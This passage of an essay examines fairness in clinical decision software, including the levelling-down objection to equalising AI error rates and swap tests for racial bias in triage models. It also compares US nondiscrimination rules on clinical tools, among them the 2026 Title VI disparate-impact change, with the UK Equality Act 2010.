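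Premise 5 is therefore too broad if it covers every change without a medical reason. It is much stronger if it covers only changes that are caused by an attribute such as race or sex and that either worsen someone's care or treat that person as inferior.

### Equal answers and worse care

Removing an unfair difference can be a mistake. Derek Parfit named the levelling-down objection in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. If equality is good in itself, blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in at least one way, because it would make them equal to the blind. Many people find that absurd, since it helps nobody.

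Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell apply the objection to AI in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They argue that many methods for making software fair measure only the gap between groups, so a developer can satisfy them by making the better-off group worse off.

Suppose a program detects 92% of heart attacks in White patients and 84% in Black patients, and each group has 1,000 heart attacks.

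| Version of the program | Missed in White patients | Missed in Black patients | Gap in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 160 | 8 points |
| Equalised by ignoring some alerts for White patients | 160 | 160 | None |
| At least 90% detection required in each group | 80 | 100 | 2 points |

The equalised version has no gap, but it misses 80 more heart attacks and finds none that the original missed. Mittelstadt and colleagues would prefer a minimum standard for every group, as in the bottom row, even though some gap remains. Reaching that standard may require better data on Black patients, or a lower threshold that also produces more false alarms. A hospital has to pay for the data or the extra false alarms, which may make levelling down tempting.

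Swap tests can lead developers to the same mistake. If the White version of a case gets level 2 and the Black version gets level 3, a developer can bring the flip rate to zero by giving both versions level 3. Both should get the level that the symptoms call for, but the test doesn't show which level that is. A developer who trains a model to avoid flips should therefore also train it on correct answers and check that no group's care has got worse.

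An egalitarian can reply that equality is one value among several, so levelling down might be better in one respect but worse overall. Egalitarians therefore don't have to recommend it. This reply is consistent, but anyone who gives it accepts that a hospital shouldn't aim only for equal answers.

The objection is weaker for a queue. If a program has been moving White patients ahead of equally ill Black patients, correcting the order makes the White patients wait longer but lets the Black patients be seen sooner. Ignoring a heart attack alert, by contrast, helps nobody unless it frees staff to treat a sicker patient.

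### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes between two kinds of discrimination. Rosenbaum (2026) explains in *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* that disparate treatment is intentional discrimination because of a trait such as race, while disparate impact occurs when a policy that seems neutral has discriminatory effects. A clinic with separate waiting rooms for Black patients commits disparate treatment. The program that selected patients by their past costs had a disparate impact because Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to qualify for help, even though race was not an input.

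A triage model that responds to the word "Black" is harder to classify. The label causes the difference, as in disparate treatment, but nobody at the hospital chose that effect. Discrimination can be intentional without being hostile. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), an employment case, a battery maker had barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead. The Supreme Court held that this was sex discrimination even if the company's motive was to protect their future children. A kidney equation with a race factor resembles that policy because someone deliberately included race, whereas a language model learns the association without anyone intending it, at least until the hospital discovers the effect and keeps using the model. A swap test can prove what caused the model's answer, but not what the hospital intended.

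### The federal rule on clinical tools

The two most important statutes are Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Title VI prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programs that receive federal money. Section 1557 covers health programs and also prohibits discrimination by sex, age or disability. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces both in health care.

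HHS's rule on clinical software is 45 CFR 92.210, part of the regulations under Section 1557. According to eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), it gives hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations three duties:

- They must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools".
- They must make continuing, reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of those traits.
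- They must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

The rule defines a tool as anything, automated or not, that a covered organisation uses to support clinical decisions. This includes paper flowcharts and, as HHS confirmed when it issued the rule in 2024, AI. The duties apply to the organisation that uses the tool, so a hospital has them even if it buys its software from someone else. A developer has them only if it is also a covered organisation, for example because it receives HHS funding. The rule may therefore not protect a person who asks a consumer chatbot about chest pain at home.

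The rule doesn't require identical answers or ban medical uses of race or sex. HHS's *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the department's civil rights office, says reasonable efforts might include testing whether a tool's output varies with the patient's race, sex or age, which is essentially a swap test. The letter calls race "more suspect" than age, because using age is more likely to have a clinical purpose backed by evidence.

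The letter also applies a version of the swap test to the old kidney equation. A hospital that still uses the race factor must make reasonable efforts to ensure that Black patients don't lose referrals or places on transplant lists that they would have received if staff had selected "non-Black". This protects the man whose estimate rose from 18.0 to 20.9. The letter doesn't discuss how the race factor also gives Black patients access to drugs such as metformin, so it offers less help with a correction that has both benefits and harms.

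The duties to identify and reduce risks apply to tools whose inputs measure a listed trait. The cost-based program had no race input, so race wouldn't have triggered those duties, though the general ban on discrimination could still have applied. A language model may read the patient's race in a note even if it has no field for race. The rule doesn't specify whether free text counts as an input that "measures" race, so a cautious hospital would assume that it does.

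A court struck down part of the 2024 regulations in October 2025. According to HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (June 2026), the decision removed only provisions that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The rest stayed in force, including the rule on clinical tools. Patients can therefore no longer rely on the gender identity provisions for protection from unnecessary mental health referrals, which were among the largest effects that Omar and colleagues found.

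### The change to Title VI in July 2026

On 23 July 2026, HHS announced that it was ending disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations. It argued that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination, so the old provisions went beyond it. It also argued that those provisions encouraged hospitals to make decisions by race to avoid trouble with regulators. The Justice Department had made a similar change to its own regulations in December 2025.

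According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), the rule took effect immediately, without a public comment period. It removed the ban on criteria that have a racially discriminatory effect. It also removed a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they weren't serving adequately. A hospital that deliberately moved Black patients forward in the queue could no longer rely on that provision.

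Patients have been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since 2001, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that only the government could enforce the regulations against it. HHS no longer enforces them, so a patient harmed by something like the cost-based program has no remedy under Title VI without evidence of intent. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as part of that evidence.

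Rosenbaum, writing about the Justice Department's earlier change, objects that the statute prohibits "discrimination" without limiting it to intentional acts, and that the first regulations, issued soon after Congress passed it, also covered effects. Her history is a good reason to think Congress accepted a broad rule. But the reading she criticises predates the current administration. The Court in *Sandoval* called it "beyond dispute" that the statute itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, as another department points out in the Federal Register (2026). The harder legal question is whether agencies may write rules that go further than the statute.

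It is also unclear how much the change affects Section 1557. LeadingAge describes the change as limited to Title VI, and the wording of the rule on clinical tools stays the same. However, the Section 1557 regulations require hospitals to follow the specific prohibitions in HHS's Title VI regulations, which no longer cover effects by race. Section 1557's general ban is separate, and Rosenbaum considers disparate impact a core part of that law. The Supreme Court could have clarified the matter in *CVS v. Doe*, a case about pharmacy benefits for people with HIV, but the case was dismissed, leaving open whether Section 1557 allows disparate impact claims (CHLPI, 2025).

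HHS still enforces both laws. In September 2026, it announced that Duke's medical school had violated Title VI and Section 1557 in its admissions (HHS, 2026). In November, the National Women's Law Center criticised another HHS rule, which narrows disability protections for people with gender dysphoria. The rule could leave transgender patients with fewer grounds for a complaint.

The new approach fits what swap tests measure. A test that changes only the word "Black" provides evidence of different treatment, which the law still prohibits when it is intentional. Swap tests miss programs that disadvantage a group without using a label, and these programs will now be the hardest to address through Title VI enforcement.

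### Race and age in British law

The Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, divides discrimination in a similar way. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

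British courts don't require a bad motive for direct discrimination. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), decided under an earlier statute, a husband and wife went to a public swimming pool when both were 61. She got in free because women could draw a state pension at 60, but he had to pay 75p because men had to wait until 65. The council meant only to help pensioners, but the House of Lords in effect applied a swap test and held that it had discriminated, because the husband would have got in free if he had been a woman. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital whose software gave Black patients less urgent care, even if nobody intended the result, although applying it to a language model's learned associations would raise new questions.

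The Act allows a defence for direct age discrimination that it generally doesn't allow for direct race discrimination. A clinic that treats patients less favourably because of their age can try to show that this is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. For example, it could defend a minimum age for screening with evidence that the disease is too rare in younger people for screening to do more good than harm. A clinic that gives Black patients less favourable care because of their race generally can't defend itself by showing that the policy saves money or works well on average.

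This difference has a moral basis as well as a medical one. Age predicts many diseases, and a rule that treats 30-year-olds and 70-year-olds differently can still treat everyone alike over a lifetime, since most people will be both ages. A rule based on race burdens the same people all their lives. But the standard of medical relevance doesn't favor age over race in advance. If race changed the best treatment and age didn't, the standard would permit using race but not age.

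British law can still allow some medical uses of race, because different treatment isn't necessarily less favourable. For example, 2019 national guidance on high blood pressure recommended a different first drug for many Black patients under 55 than for other patients of the same age. If each patient gets the drug that works best for them, neither group has clearly received worse care. Under the Act, courts also compare people whose circumstances are not materially different, so they must decide which medical differences are relevant.

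The cost-based program would probably count as indirect discrimination in Britain. Its makers could argue that predicting costs was a legitimate aim, but a hospital that wanted to help the sickest patients would struggle to show that using the program was proportionate once it knew that predicting illness worked better.

| Attribute | US rule on clinical tools | Equality Act 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Covered | Direct discrimination generally can't be justified |
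| Sex | Covered | Direct discrimination generally can't be justified, with some exceptions |
| Age | Covered, with less scrutiny likely | Direct discrimination can be justified |
| Psychiatric history | Covered if it counts as a disability | Covered if it counts as a disability |
| Gender identity | Specific provisions void since 2025 | Covers gender reassignment |
| Income or homelessness | Not listed | Not a protected characteristic |

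Neither law protects a patient from worse care solely because he is homeless, the case in the bottom row, even though audits have found some of their strongest effects for homelessness. A homeless patient could complain of discrimination if the effect also fell mainly on people of one race or on disabled people, where the law still recognises that kind of claim. Otherwise he would have to show that the care itself was negligent, which is a complaint about bad medicine rather than discrimination. The moral accounts do cover his case, because homelessness is socially salient, the delay harms someone who is already badly off, and a hospital that knew about the effect and ignored it would be treating his interests as less important than other people's.
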